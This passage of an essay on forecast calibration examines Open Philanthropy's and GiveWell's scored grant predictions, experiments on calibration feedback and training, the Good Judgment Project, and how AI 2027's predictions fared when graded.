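| 30–40% | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 69 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 86 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 65 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 34 | 83% |
| Above 90% | 8 | 5 | 63% |

The mean Brier score was 0.217, about 13% better than the 0.25 that staff would have got by always forecasting 50%. In his talk, Prieto split the score into miscalibration (0.004) minus discrimination (0.037) plus base-rate uncertainty (0.250). Perfect calibration would have improved the score only to 0.213.

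Although the average was better, a quarter of the focus areas did no better than someone who always said 50%. For comparison, Prieto mentions that untrained volunteers in the first year of an IARPA tournament scored 0.21 and that the combined forecasts on Metaculus averaged 0.150. Both groups answered different questions from Open Philanthropy's investigators and could update their forecasts, while the investigators never revised theirs.

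### Eight forecasts above 90%

Prieto's main criticism of the staff's calibration is that they were overconfident at 90% and above. But the last row of the table leaves out forecasts of exactly 90%, which count in the 80–90% row, where 83% of the events happened. Above 90%, only five of the eight events happened.

Even with only eight forecasts, three misses are a lot at such high probabilities. If all eight were independent, calibrated forecasts of 95%, three or more would miss only about 0.6% of the time. At 91%, that would happen about 3% of the time. Open Philanthropy's method for drawing its ranges gives a 90% chance that the real rate at which such forecasts come true is between about 34% and 83%.

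The result is still fragile. This row stands out partly because it's the worst of ten, and the chance that at least one row in ten would look this bad is about 6%, rather than 0.6%. The misses may also have come from a single troubled grant. The investigators graded their own forecasts, so one generous or harsh grade could matter. With two misses instead of three, the 0.6% would also rise to about 6%.

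This is probably enough evidence for staff to stop writing 95% so readily, but not enough to determine what they should write instead. Prieto advises the typical forecaster to lower predictions that feel almost certain, but says each person should look at their own chart first because calibration varied a lot between people. If the staff had written 63% for all eight predictions, their average score would have improved by only about 0.001.

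When Open Philanthropy posted the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader argued that small errors at both ends of the scale add up to decent evidence of overconfidence. Prieto responded by fitting a line through the ten points on the calibration chart. A slope of 1 would mean perfect calibration, and a lower slope would suggest overconfidence. The 95% range for the slope was 0.772 to 0.996. But this method gives the row of eight forecasts as much weight as the row of 151, so the same three misses have a large effect. When he pooled all the forecasts into two groups, above and below 50%, he found only weak evidence of overconfidence.

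### Why the forecasts discriminated so little

Open Philanthropy's forecasts scored 0.037 for discrimination, out of a possible 0.25. Muehlhauser, who wrote the organisation's internal guide to forecasting, suspected that people can become well calibrated just by reflecting on the limits of what they know, but have to gather information about each case to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Prieto reports that investigators made most of their forecasts in seconds or minutes. He wasn't sure that more careful forecasts would be worth the time, since calibration alone is useful and investigators have other work to do.

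The choice of questions may also explain the low figure. Just over half of the scored forecasts were above 40% and no higher than 70%. A forum reader suggested that investigators might be picking the questions they felt most unsure about, and Prieto agreed this was possible. If so, more research would help less than choosing different questions.

Forecasts about the distant future were about as accurate as forecasts about the near future, probably mainly because of which questions people chose. About half of the predictions were for no more than two years ahead, and only 13% were for four years ahead or more. Prieto suggests that investigators avoided distant questions that looked hopelessly hard. In the IARPA tournaments, where the organisers set the questions, accuracy fell as the time to the outcome grew. On PredictionBook, a site where users choose their own questions, scores tended to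 improve as that time grew.

The sprint group can't choose its distant questions this way. Its plan depends on the automation of AI research, so the group has to forecast that, however hard the question is.

### The predictions without a grade

Of the 1,345 predictions that had come due, 602 had no true or false grade. Investigators had marked 115 of these "not assessed" because they were too vague, would have taken too long to check, or depended on a condition or grant that never happened. The other 487 were overdue, mostly because the grants were still active and investigators would grade the predictions when they wrote up a renewal. A further 57 predictions had no end date, so nobody could ever mark them false.

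If the overdue predictions eventually scored 0.25 on average, the overall score would rise from 0.217 to 0.230. If they averaged 0.30, it would rise to about 0.25, and the organisation would lose its advantage over always saying 50%. There's no particular reason to expect a result that bad, but GiveWell's experience shows that a miss can go unnoticed when a prediction is graded late.

### GiveWell's forecasts

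GiveWell (2017) said it was experimenting with numerical forecasts and had not yet decided how often or how thoroughly to revisit them. It followed up on individual forecasts but did not gather them into one database until 2023. Its researchers made 660 forecasts between 2021 and 2023, and *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (GiveWell, 2024) reports on the 198 that had results.

The researchers were mildly overconfident in both directions. They slightly overestimated the chances of events they thought likely and slightly underestimated the chances of events they thought unlikely. For example, their forecasts in the 10–20% range averaged 17%, but 25% of those events happened.

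GiveWell thought it had learned more from the forecasts it couldn't settle. Researchers had often predicted the result of an analysis, such as a new estimate of a programme's cost-effectiveness, but hadn't done the analysis by the forecast's date. Sometimes the grant was running late, and sometimes they hadn't thought carefully about when new data would arrive. GiveWell concluded that it and the organisations it funds are often optimistic about timelines.

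People running ordinary health programmes underestimated how long their work would take, even though they didn't believe the world was about to change. An AI safety group that misses its deadlines therefore can't assume that urgency is the only cause. It would probably be late anyway, though urgency may make the error worse.

### Thirteen forecasts about one grant

In January 2022 GiveWell recommended about $65 million for Dispensers for Safe Water, a programme that the charity Evidence Action runs in Kenya, Uganda and Malawi. The programme installs chlorine tanks beside village wells and taps, and people turn a valve to add chlorine to their water container before filling it. GiveWell's *Lookback*, published in September 2025, grades all thirteen forecasts its researchers made about the grant.

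| Subject of the forecasts | Number | Average probability | Came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Action's monitoring data | 7 | 61% | 6 |
| Government approval, and finishing installation on schedule | 2 | 72.5% | 1 |
| Cost-effectiveness of the grant | 1 | 60% | 0 |
| GiveWell's own steps towards expanding the programme | 3 | 70% | 0 |
| All | 13 | 65% | 7 |

GiveWell describes these forecasts as reasonably well calibrated and slightly over-optimistic. The calibration claim is fair, since a calibrated forecaster would get seven or fewer right more than a quarter of the time. But the Brier score works out at 0.279, which is worse than always saying 50%. The researchers were best at predicting what Evidence Action's data would show and worst at predicting how quickly their own organisation would act.

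The cost-effectiveness forecast was one of those GiveWell could not settle in 2024. Its researchers had given a 60% chance that, by April 2023, they would estimate the programme to be at least six to eight times as cost-effective as giving people cash. They had not updated the estimate by then, so they left the forecast open and later marked it false.

A forecast that GiveWell marked true is also in doubt. The researchers had predicted that people in the new areas would use the dispensers about as much as people in the old ones, and Evidence Action's monitoring data matched that prediction. But a separate study in Kenya, partly funded by GiveWell, found much lower use than the monitoring had. GiveWell then paid for independent surveys in Uganda and Malawi. GiveWell's *Following the Data on Dispensers for Safe Water* reports that about 2 million people were using the dispensers, not the 5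 million estimated earlier.

GiveWell blames five or six smaller errors. For example, Evidence Action's staff measured chlorine by matching the colour of a water sample to a colour wheel, and they may have read it favourably. The forecast could still be true, because it compared new areas with old ones and the monitoring may have exaggerated both. But grading the thirteen forecasts, however honestly, could not have revealed the main problem, because the grades relied on the same monitoring. The sprint group would have a similar problem if it settled a prediction about the influence of its evaluations by asking the colleague who manages its relations with AI companies.

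### Reviews of past grants

In 2025 GiveWell began publishing full reviews that compare what it expected from a grant with what it now thinks happened. *What We’ve Learned from Our First Lookbacks* covers the first two. It estimates that a $17 million grant to New Incentives, which pays Nigerian parents small sums to have their children vaccinated, prevented about 7,900 deaths, up from an original estimate of 4,300. The programme had cost about $20 per child instead of $40. The second review covers a grant to Helen Keller Intl for vitamin A supplements in Nigeria. GiveWell now expects the first two years of spending to prevent about 450 deaths, down from 2,200, mainly because fewer children seem to have lacked vitamin A and more would have received supplements anyway.

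These are estimates from GiveWell's models, which can be wrong when it reviews a grant as well as when it makes one. Twelve days after publishing the New Incentives review, GiveWell found a mistake in its calculation of the cost of preventing a death. It corrected its estimate of the deaths that $120 million of funding would prevent from about 27,000 to about 45,000. It also decided that the figure had been misleading, because some of the money was still unspent, and based the review on the first $17 million instead. It still concluded that New Incentives had beaten expectations. The mistake had made GiveWell's own grant look worse than it was, which suggests that carelessness can distort a review as well as self-interest.

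A later review shows how hard it can be to tell how well a grant did. GiveWell, which funds mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of Congo through the Against Malaria Foundation, compared children born just before and just after nets arrived in their province. In GiveWell's public webinar *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), a programme director reported that the result was very close to the 25% reduction in child mortality that GiveWell had expected. But GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”* gives a 16% reduction for children born in the year after a campaign, with a margin of error that includes no effect. The two figures may come from different versions of the analysis, but someone who heard only the webinar would be more confident than the footnotes justify.

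GiveWell also chooses which grants to review. It picked the first two because they were large or otherwise important, enough time had passed, and the findings could inform coming decisions. Those reasons are sensible, but we can't infer from grants chosen this way how its typical grant did. Outsiders sometimes notice what an organisation has not reviewed. *GiveWell raised less than its 10th percentile forecast in 2023* credits a reader with spotting that GiveWell had raised $355 million that year, which was below its own 80% range. Results should fall below a good forecaster's 80% range one time in ten, so a single miss is weak evidence of bad forecasting. But GiveWell sets its standard for funding partly by how much money it expects to have, so a forecast like this affects many grants.

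### Grading oneself, and the temptation to inflate

At Open Philanthropy, the investigator who writes a prediction usually also grades it, because they are in contact with the grantee. Prieto warns that people may unintentionally choose easy questions or give themselves the benefit of the doubt. The temptation to grade generously is probably stronger when an investigator grades old predictions while recommending a renewal, because they then have a reason to find that the first grant went well.

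In his talk, Prieto explained that bringing in outsiders is hard because much of the information is confidential, they would need a lot of background to judge the questions, and pestering grantees for results could damage relations with them. Open Philanthropy was trying a more modest approach, in which a colleague would read the write-up and suggest which predictions the investigator should make, so that investigators couldn't stick to easy or unimportant ones. Prieto thought it was too early to tell whether this helped. A ten-person group could do this more easily, since everyone already knows the projects.

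Investigators may also inflate a forecast to win approval for a grant. A reader of the forum version of Open Philanthropy's post suggested this as one possible cause of the poor results above 90%, since someone trying to sell an idea might write 90% to sound confident. Doing so would barely hurt their score, and only years after the grant was paid. If an investigator believes 60% and writes 90%, the expected Brier penalty for that forecast rises from 0.24 to 0.33, which adds less than 0.002 to the average over 50 forecasts.

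The published counts show little sign that investigators inflated their probabilities on a large scale. Only 2% of the predictions were about something bad happening, so widespread inflation should have pushed the average probability well above the share that came true. The average must have been between about 45% and 55%, based on the limits of each row in the table, and 51% of the events happened. This comparison can't rule out inflation by a few people or on the most contested grants, and it relies on investigators' grades of their own predictions.

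Inflating forecasts benefits investigators only if the people who approve grants use them, and it's unclear how much they do. Prieto wrote on the forum that he thought decision-makers treated predictions as just one piece of evidence. In his talk he said that some colleagues saw little value in writing predictions, partly because they had so little to do with decisions. Yet he was also "very scared" of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops working well once people aim for it. If Open Philanthropy gave the forecasts more weight, they would matter more to decisions, but investigators would have more reason to inflate them. To get around this, the person who approves the grant could write down their own probabilities before seeing the investigator's. If one investigator's numbers are regularly higher than both the approver's and the results, the organisation can correct for it.

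In 2021 the forecaster Nuño Sempere reviewed what people had done with their 2018 and 2019 grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which gives many of its grants to people working on AI safety. His review avoided the problem of self-grading, since an outsider has less reason to be kind to a fund's choices. But he relied largely on quick online searches, and it's hard to tell from a search whether someone produced nothing or just never posted it. He also judged how well projects had gone rather than how well probabilities had matched outcomes, so his review can help show whether the fund picked good projects, but not whether its managers were overconfident.

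### Did the grades change any decisions?

Neither funder has shown that scoring its forecasts led it to make or refuse a particular grant. Open Philanthropy gave investigators their calibration charts, hoping they would find them useful, but according to Prieto's slides, its predictions did not seem to be getting more accurate over time. This is disappointing but not conclusive, because the questions may have become harder and many investigators had probably seen few results by then. After its 2024 analysis, GiveWell set up forecasting training and a tournament for its staff. It also planned to repeat the analysis every year, but doesn't seem to have published another one covering all its forecasts.

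GiveWell's reviews of whole grants have had clearer effects. After the independent surveys, it stopped funding the chlorine dispensers in Uganda and Malawi, and it has included outside surveys in all its recent safe water grants. In the webinar, a researcher who had reviewed several grants for advising governments told GiveWell's donors that he now spends less time on detailed models and more on asking officials how a programme is supposed to work. He also said that nobody could have foreseen some delays, such as those caused by the pandemic, but that GiveWell should have expected a presidential election to delay a malaria vaccine programme in Kenya.

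New data and a close look at the original reasoning changed these decisions. GiveWell would not have learned from a Brier score to distrust the colour wheel. This supports recording reasons as well as probabilities in a journal entry. GiveWell's chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, said in the webinar that, as far as he knew, such systematic reviews are extremely rare among funders, so there is little to compare GiveWell's experience with.

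There is even less evidence for AI safety. GiveWell doesn't work in the field, and the text of Prieto's post gives no separate score for Open Philanthropy's AI grants, although the database can group results by team. Forecasts about those grants could be among the better ones, or AI could be in the quarter of areas where forecasts did no better than always saying 50%. Prieto wondered in his talk whether investigators should spend less time on predictions about single grants and more on broad questions of strategy. Most of the predictions in the 2022 results concerned the near future, and many were about hiring, publishing or renewing a grant. Even a good score on those wouldn't show that a funder was right about how soon powerful AI would arrive.

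## Whether keeping score reduces overconfidence

Open Philanthropy gave its investigators calibration charts, and their forecasts didn't seem to improve. But nobody knows how the investigators would have done without the charts. Psychologists can test the effect of feedback by giving it to some people and withholding it from others.

Forecasters can get outcome feedback, which is whether each event happened, and performance feedback, which describes their overall record, for example that only 70% of the events they put at 90% came true. A journal can provide both, though a small group waits a long time for enough outcomes to judge its record.

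### What one round of feedback can do

In *Training for calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people 11 sessions of 200 two-choice general-knowledge questions. After each session, the researchers showed participants a chart of their calibration and discussed it with them for five to ten minutes. Participants improved considerably, but almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The pattern was the same in a second experiment with only three sessions. About a third of the participants seemed to use probabilities well on some tasks before any training.

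Needing only one round is encouraging, but 200 questions is a lot for a journal. In the invented ledger, the sprint group settled 30 predictions in a little over two years. At that pace, it would need about 15 years to settle 200.

In *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, Stone and Opel (2000) compared feedback with teaching. Their subjects were 84 students who knew little about art history and who made 100 judgements per round. The students viewed slides of artworks, at five a minute, and gave the probability that each work came from the later of two periods, such as the Renaissance rather than the Middle Ages. Half the slides were hard and half were easy.

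The researchers then randomly divided the students. Some received a chart of their own calibration, a few minutes of individual explanation, and advice to avoid extreme probabilities where appropriate. Others heard a half-hour lecture on art history, and the rest did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged 100 new slides. In the table, overconfidence is the average confidence minus the share of correct answers, so a negative number means underconfidence.

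| What the students received | Slides | Overconfidence before and after (points) | Right answers before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on their calibration | Hard | 18.8 → 10.6 | 56% → 58% |
| Feedback on their calibration | Easy | 4.2 → −2.2 | 73% → 75% |
| Lecture on art history | Hard | 17.6 → 18.4 | 57% → 71% |
| Lecture on art history | Easy | 4.1 → 11.2 | 74% → 81% |
| Neither | Hard | 18.8 → 16.8 | 58% → 60% |
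| Neither | Easy | 4.9 → 2.3 | 75% → 79% |

Feedback reduced overconfidence on the hard slides by about eight points, but its advantage over doing nothing was only just statistically significant there and wasn't significant on the easy slides. The students improved mainly by avoiding extreme answers, and they got no better at telling the periods apart. After the feedback they rarely wrote 0% or 100%, and most of their probabilities lay between 30% and 70%.

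The lecture improved discrimination, at least on the hard slides, but it also made students more confident. On the easy slides their overconfidence nearly tripled. Stone and Opel suspect that the lecture made the characteristics of each period sound too much like firm rules, so the students thought they had learned more than they had. They compare this with an older experiment by Oskamp, in which psychologists and students became more confident with each instalment they read about one man's life, but hardly more accurate. People who read about AI all day may have a similar problem. They are learning, but unless they score their forecasts they can't tell how much the forecasts have improved.

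Still, the lecture produced the best forecasts. On the hard slides, the average Brier score improved from 0.287 to 0.233 after the lecture and from 0.293 to 0.259 after the feedback. Only the lecture was significantly better than doing nothing. A group that wants accurate forecasts therefore has to study the subject as well as its own record.

Feedback can also make people more overconfident. When Stankov and Crawford gave people their results on a vocabulary test, overconfidence rose, presumably because people felt they were doing better than they were. Stone and Opel describe an experiment with the opposite result, in which Arkes and others gave people five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who learned their results were slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while the rest were overconfident. So a journal may help most when its first results are worse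 than expected. If a group's first three projects happen to go well, the group may overrate its forecasts and write down 95% confidence next time.

### Whether the improvement lasts

If feedback works only because people try harder when they expect to see the answer, its effect should disappear when the feedback stops. Niu and Harvey (2022), in *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, tested this online. Participants saw ten years of inflation figures for an unnamed country, forecast the next year's figure, and gave the probability that their forecast was within 20% of the true one. They did this for twenty countries. One group saw the true figure after each of the first ten forecasts, and nobody saw the true figures for the last ten.

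In the first experiment, with 87 people in the analysis, the group with feedback was overconfident by 24 points in both halves, while the group without it went from 29 points to 38. The benefit lasted, but feedback mainly kept overconfidence from growing. People without feedback seem to have assumed that practice was making them better. People with feedback were still badly overconfident, and the lasting effect covered only ten more forecasts in the same sitting, which is little evidence of how they would do a year later.

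The feedback also roughly halved people's tendency to overestimate inflation. But it made their forecasts more scattered, which offset the improvement and left the average error the same as without feedback. Niu and Harvey suggest that the true figures made inflation look more erratic than people had assumed, and that people then imitated this in their forecasts. Similarly, a team that finishes one project badly late could double its next estimate and then halve the one after that.

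In a second experiment, with 388 people in the analysis, some people received feedback after every forecast, some after every second one, and some after every fifth. Feedback reduced overconfidence by about four points on average, and receiving it more often didn't help more. This matches Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's result that people learn most of what they can from feedback almost at once.

The type of question seems to matter more than the amount of feedback. In the earlier experiments that Niu and Harvey review, outcome feedback tended to reduce misplaced confidence when all the questions covered one subject, for example by asking which of two causes of death is more common in Sweden. It mostly failed with unrelated general-knowledge questions. This is a reason to review a journal's delivery forecasts together, since they concern the same people finishing similar work. A mixed list of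 predictions about hiring, new laws and AI capabilities is probably closer to a general-knowledge quiz.

### Better judgement or just less confidence

An overconfident person who lowers every probability will look better calibrated without having learned which judgements to be confident in. To distinguish that learning from a general lowering of probabilities, researchers need a task on which people start out underconfident.

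In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel (2024) tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial online course lasting three to four hours. The course combined repeated quizzes and feedback with techniques such as the equivalent bet, in which you imagine you can win $1,000 either by having the right answer or by spinning a wheel whose chance of winning equals your stated confidence. If you would rather spin the wheel, your stated confidence is too high.

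The analysts answered questions about the populations of large cities. For 20 cities they gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true figure, and for 20 pairs of cities they judged a statement true or false and gave their confidence. Before the course their ranges were far too narrow, but they were underconfident on the true-or-false questions. Afterwards their ranges were much better, but they were even more underconfident on the true-or-false questions. How much an analyst improved on one task was unrelated to how much they improved on the other.

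After the course, the analysts in Kelly and Mandel's study were still overconfident on one task and more underconfident than before on the other. These errors nearly cancelled out, so the average bias across both tasks fell from 21 points of overconfidence to 1. The study had no control group, and most analysts took the second test within a few days of finishing the course. Still, the course seems mainly to have made them less confident, because the opposite results on the two tasks are hard to explain if it had taught them to recognise when they were likely to be right. Kelly and Mandel point out that the course materials cover overconfidence much more than underconfidence.

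Lower confidence still helps someone who is reliably overconfident. It would have helped the sprint group, which gave itself a 90% chance of meeting a deadline after two late projects. But the group found in its review that lowering every number would have made its 30% forecast worse, so a group should look at each kind of forecast separately before lowering its forecasts.

### From general knowledge to one's own field

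A company or research group could save a lot of time if its staff could learn calibration on quiz questions and apply it to their work. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found modest improvements on several related tasks and none on two others. *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains* (Babadimas, Boras and colleagues, 2019) tested the idea on 54 petroleum engineering students and recent graduates in Adelaide.

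The participants gave ranges they were 80% sure contained the answers to questions such as how many countries the Nile crosses. Then 25 of them received a document with their own results, an explanation of overconfidence, and advice to give wider ranges. Everyone took a second general-knowledge test and one on petroleum engineering, which included a question about how much stiffer sandstone is than coal.

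Before training, the trained group's ranges contained the true answer only 42% of the time. Afterwards, they contained it about 60% of the time on general knowledge, but only about 50% on petroleum engineering, where the untrained group did just as well. The training therefore seems not to have helped when the subject changed, although the question format was identical.

Babadimas and colleagues are more cautious, because 50% was still significantly better than the trained group's starting score of 42%. Some of the skill may have carried over, and the untrained group may have started slightly ahead. The sample was small, and the researchers matched the groups on their first scores rather than assigning people at random. They also moved two people who failed a short quiz on the training into the untrained group. The result seems inconclusive, and any transfer was far from complete.

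More than half of the participants had already taken a course that taught calibration, but they were about as overconfident as the others. The researchers think these participants had lost the skill because they hadn't practised it or received regular feedback. Simply reminding people to apply what they learned might help, but this experiment didn't test that.

Babadimas and colleagues cite work by Bornstein and Zickafoose in which training on general-knowledge questions made people less overconfident about their memory of events they had witnessed, but didn't improve their calibration more generally. An AI safety group could reasonably spend an afternoon on quiz questions, as long as it doesn't assume that this also calibrates its forecasts about AI.

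### The Good Judgment Project

Forecasting tournaments are much closer to strategy than quizzes are. Between 2011 and 2015, university teams competed in IARPA's yearly tournaments to forecast world events, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date. In *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues describe the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which they helped to run. The project recruited volunteers and randomly assigned them to conditions to compare several ways of improving their forecasts.

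| What the project did | Compared with | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|
| Recruited and kept better forecasters | Forecasters in rival research programmes | About 10% of the project's lead |
| Trained forecasters in probabilistic reasoning | Forecasters without training | About 10% |
| Had people work in teams, or bet against each other in prediction markets | Forecasters working alone | About 10% |
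| Combined individual forecasts with better formulas | A simple average | About 35% |

These gains have different baselines, so they can't be added together. The largest came from the way forecasts were combined and didn't require anyone to change their mind. The best formulas moved the combined forecast further from 50%, because an average of many people's forecasts tends to be too cautious. If several people have different evidence and each says 70%, their combined evidence may justify more than 70%. Adjusting the average this way would be dangerous for the sprint group, because its members read the same news and attended the same retreat.

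*Developing expert political judgment* (2016) covers forecasting training over all four years of the tournaments. The training took less than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% compared with no training. Forecasters learned to start from base rates, average independent estimates, update on new evidence according to its strength, and watch for common biases. In the first year, some volunteers instead learned to question their assumptions and imagine best and worst cases, which worked about equally well.

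That is an impressive improvement for an hour of training. But the people without training could also see their scores and rankings, so the trial shows what training adds for people who already keep score, not whether keeping score helps. The analysis also left out anyone who answered 30 questions or fewer in a year, so it applies to people who stuck with the task.

In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick a box for each principle they had used to explain a forecast. Forecasts based on comparison with similar past cases were more accurate than the others. Forecasts whose explanations mentioned a review of past mistakes were less accurate, probably because people tend to review their mistakes after a bad forecast. Neither result shows causation, but the first fits the advice to begin with a base rate.

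Volunteers who returned for another year didn't forecast significantly better than newcomers, even though they had spent months making forecasts and seeing their scores. This is probably the project's least encouraging result for anyone who hopes that a journal alone will improve their judgement. People who made more forecasts per question were generally more accurate, which suggests that updating helps. But they may also have been better informed, and updating often let them use news that arrived after their first forecast.

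Each year the project picked the top 2% of its forecasters, called them superforecasters, and put them in teams with each other. Their accuracy didn't fall back towards the average, although some experts had expected it to because they thought these forecasters had merely been lucky. The project had clearly found people with real skill, but it had also given them excellent colleagues and a flattering title. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well the same people would have done without the title, or how ordinary forecasters would have done with it. A group of ten can't select its top 2%, but it can give more weight to members who have forecast well on many separate questions.

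Moore, Swift, Minster and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, followed thousands of the project's forecasters over three years and hundreds of events. As more information came in, the forecasters' confidence and accuracy rose at roughly the same rate. They were overconfident by only about three percentage points, mainly in their most confident forecasts. Those who had both training and teamwork were overconfident by about one point.

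Tetlock and colleagues think scoring itself may explain why the volunteers in their tournament showed so little overconfidence, since tournaments damage the reputation of people who update badly. That is possible, but the volunteers were unusual in that they had chosen to enter a scored contest and few had a personal stake in the events they forecast, such as whether Russia tested a missile. The lawyers who forecast their own cases had a stake, as a team forecasting its own project does, and were considerably more overconfident.

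**Political attitudes.** In 2014 Tetlock and colleagues also suspected that people on opposite sides of a heated debate would make more careful claims if they had to compete in forecasting tournaments. Mellers, Tetlock and Arkes (2019) reported in *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* that taking part made people's political attitudes more moderate. Something similar might happen to people who disagree fiercely about AI timelines. But a more moderate opinion isn't necessarily more accurate. If powerful AI is two years away, someone who changes their forecast from two years to ten has become less accurate.

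### Tests of written records

Few experiments have tested what happens when people reread something they wrote. Davies (1987) reported that people show less hindsight bias if they return to the thoughts they had before learning an outcome, which supports rereading the journal entry at the start of a review. The finding is also consistent with recording arguments as well as numbers, since a reader can't tell from a probability alone why another outcome once seemed likely.

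In *Investor memory of past performance is positively biased and predicts overconfidence*, Walters and Fernbach (2021) asked investors to recall the returns on their most important trades of the previous year and then look them up. On average, the investors remembered doing better than they had. Those who overestimated their returns the most were also more overconfident and traded more often. In another experiment, people who looked up their earlier trades were less overconfident and traded less than people who relied on memory.

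This is good evidence for consulting a record, because the researchers changed only whether people looked at one. But the record was the kind brokers already keep for their customers, without reasons or probabilities. An AI safety group that has never kept a journal could do much the same thing today by looking up the delivery dates of its last ten projects.

No published trial seems to have tested decision journals by assigning some people or teams to keep one and comparing their later decisions with those of others. Such a trial would be hard to run because researchers would have to ask the group without journals for probabilities to measure its overconfidence, and giving probabilities is part of keeping a journal. They would also need years to collect enough major decisions. They could start with an easier trial, such as asking some teams to look up their past delays before setting a deadline.

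### Few questions and slow answers

In the experiments that support feedback, people answered many similar questions and soon learned the results. Stone and Opel's students judged 100 slides in about twenty minutes and saw their charts shortly afterwards. Niu and Harvey's participants learned each inflation figure as soon as they made their forecast. The Good Judgment Project's volunteers waited much longer, but they could choose from 100 to 150 questions a year, and the organisers worded the questions carefully and determined the answers for everyone.

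The sprint group's major decisions offer much less to learn from. Its five predictions overlapped, and nobody could know until 2029 whether the one about full automation was right.

The group's delivery forecasts are the most likely to improve. It can break each project into stages and forecast when each will end, which could easily give it 40 related predictions a year with clear answers. If the experiments are a guide, the group should learn most of what it can from its first honestly scored chart, and will then need to keep checking that it hasn't forgotten the lesson.

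The evidence gives little reason to expect that lesson to carry over to forecasts about AI capabilities. Petroleum engineers may have lost most of the benefit when the questions changed from rivers to rocks, and "this test will be ready in March" differs much more from "AI will do all AI research by 2028". The members might recognise that they are overconfident about deadlines and still see no connection with their 70% forecast for full automation. They might also lower the 70% only because they now distrust high numbers, but the new number would be no better founded. To find out whether the forecast is too high, they need evidence about AI progress and a record of how similar forecasts have turned out.

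## How published AI forecasts have fared when graded

Several people who expect powerful AI to arrive soon have published forecasts with dates and later graded them, so the sprint group can check how forecasts like its own turned out. If urgency makes people overconfident about AI, we would expect most of these forecasts to have come true late or not at all.

### The pace of *AI 2027*

The best known of these forecasts is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story in which AI systems take over programming in early 2027 and speed up AI research so much that, about a year later, they are far better than the best humans at every mental task. It includes many predicted figures, such as revenue and test scores. In early 2026 the group behind it, the AI Futures Project, compared those figures with what had happened.

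AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that overall progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year compared with the predicted $18 billion. Progress was much slower than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of AI systems on real software problems. The authors had expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

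The overall figure depends a lot on the averaging method. In the scenario, AI fully automates coding at the start of 2027, 1.75 years after publication. The authors divide 1.75 years by the pace to get a new date, and the table shows the dates this formula gives for four of their averages.

| Average | Pace | Coding fully automated at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest average by category | 58% | April 2028 |
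| Headline figure | 65% | December 2027 |
| Mean of single predictions | 75% | End of July 2027 |
| Median of single predictions | 84% | End of April 2027 |

The authors prefer to average by category because seven of the fifteen predictions are about computing power, which they consider less informative than what AI systems can do with it. This is reasonable, and averaging by category made their scenario look less accurate, so they probably didn't choose it to flatter themselves. But the choice of average alone moves the date by almost a year.

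For one item, the authors had to choose between two versions of their forecast. Their published graph of how quickly AI systems would become able to complete longer coding tasks contained an error and showed faster growth than their model typically predicted. Actual progress was 0.66 times as fast as the graph predicted, but 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the model in which AI masters coding by March 2027. Because readers saw the graph, 0.66 is the fairer grade for the published forecast, while 1.04 is better evidence about the model. Using 1.04 instead of 0.66 would raise a simple average of fifteen predictions by only about 2.5 points, but it would change whether the authors were right about the trend they consider most informative.

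The lowest grade is also the hardest to interpret, because it compares one educated guess with another. It covers how much AI was speeding up the software side of AI research, which nobody can observe directly. The authors estimated that this speedup had moved at only 17% of the predicted pace. In the comments on Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, they explained that this was mostly because they had overestimated how large the speedup already was when they wrote the forecast. By the end of 2025, it had reached roughly the level they had assumed for that April, but its growth since the forecast was close to what they expected.

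In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its overall estimate to between 70% and 90%. Part of the increase may come from a change in what it graded. It dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the miss on SWE-bench Verified, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, which had mostly gone well. Company valuations had also caught up. The project graded them at 44% of the predicted pace in February, but a few months later it thought they were about on trend. Its biggest error by August was about public opinion, because a survey it had chosen showed no increase in concern about AI.

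The authors also judged most of the scenario's descriptive predictions to be on pace. These grades are less informative, because the authors graded their own predictions and some were easy. They admit that one long passage about how companies train AI systems was already true when they published it. They overestimated the leading company's advantage over its competitors, which they had predicted would be three to nine months. By early 2026 they thought it was two months at most.

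### A scenario is not a median forecast

A pace below 100% can still be consistent with what the authors expected. In November 2025 they added a note to the scenario explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI (artificial general intelligence), and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median can differ a lot when a forecast has a long tail. Suppose someone gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving before 2027, 18% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 11% in 2029, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative chance passes 50%.

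In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland, a co-author, gives a more practical reason for the date. When the team began writing, 2027 was lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast. His median had moved later by the time they published, but changing the dates in the story would have been a lot of work.

Although Lifland co-wrote the scenario, he expected AI to match the best human programmers only in 2030. At a constant pace, that would mean progress at a little over a third of the scenario's speed, so the 65% result was slower than the scenario but faster than he expected. The comparison with his forecast is rough because he thought growth in computing power would slow down.

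However, the authors called the scenario their "best guess" and put the year in its title, so readers could easily take it as a forecast that AGI would arrive in 2027. Anyone who publishes a scenario can avoid this by printing their median forecast next to it.

### How the authors' timelines moved

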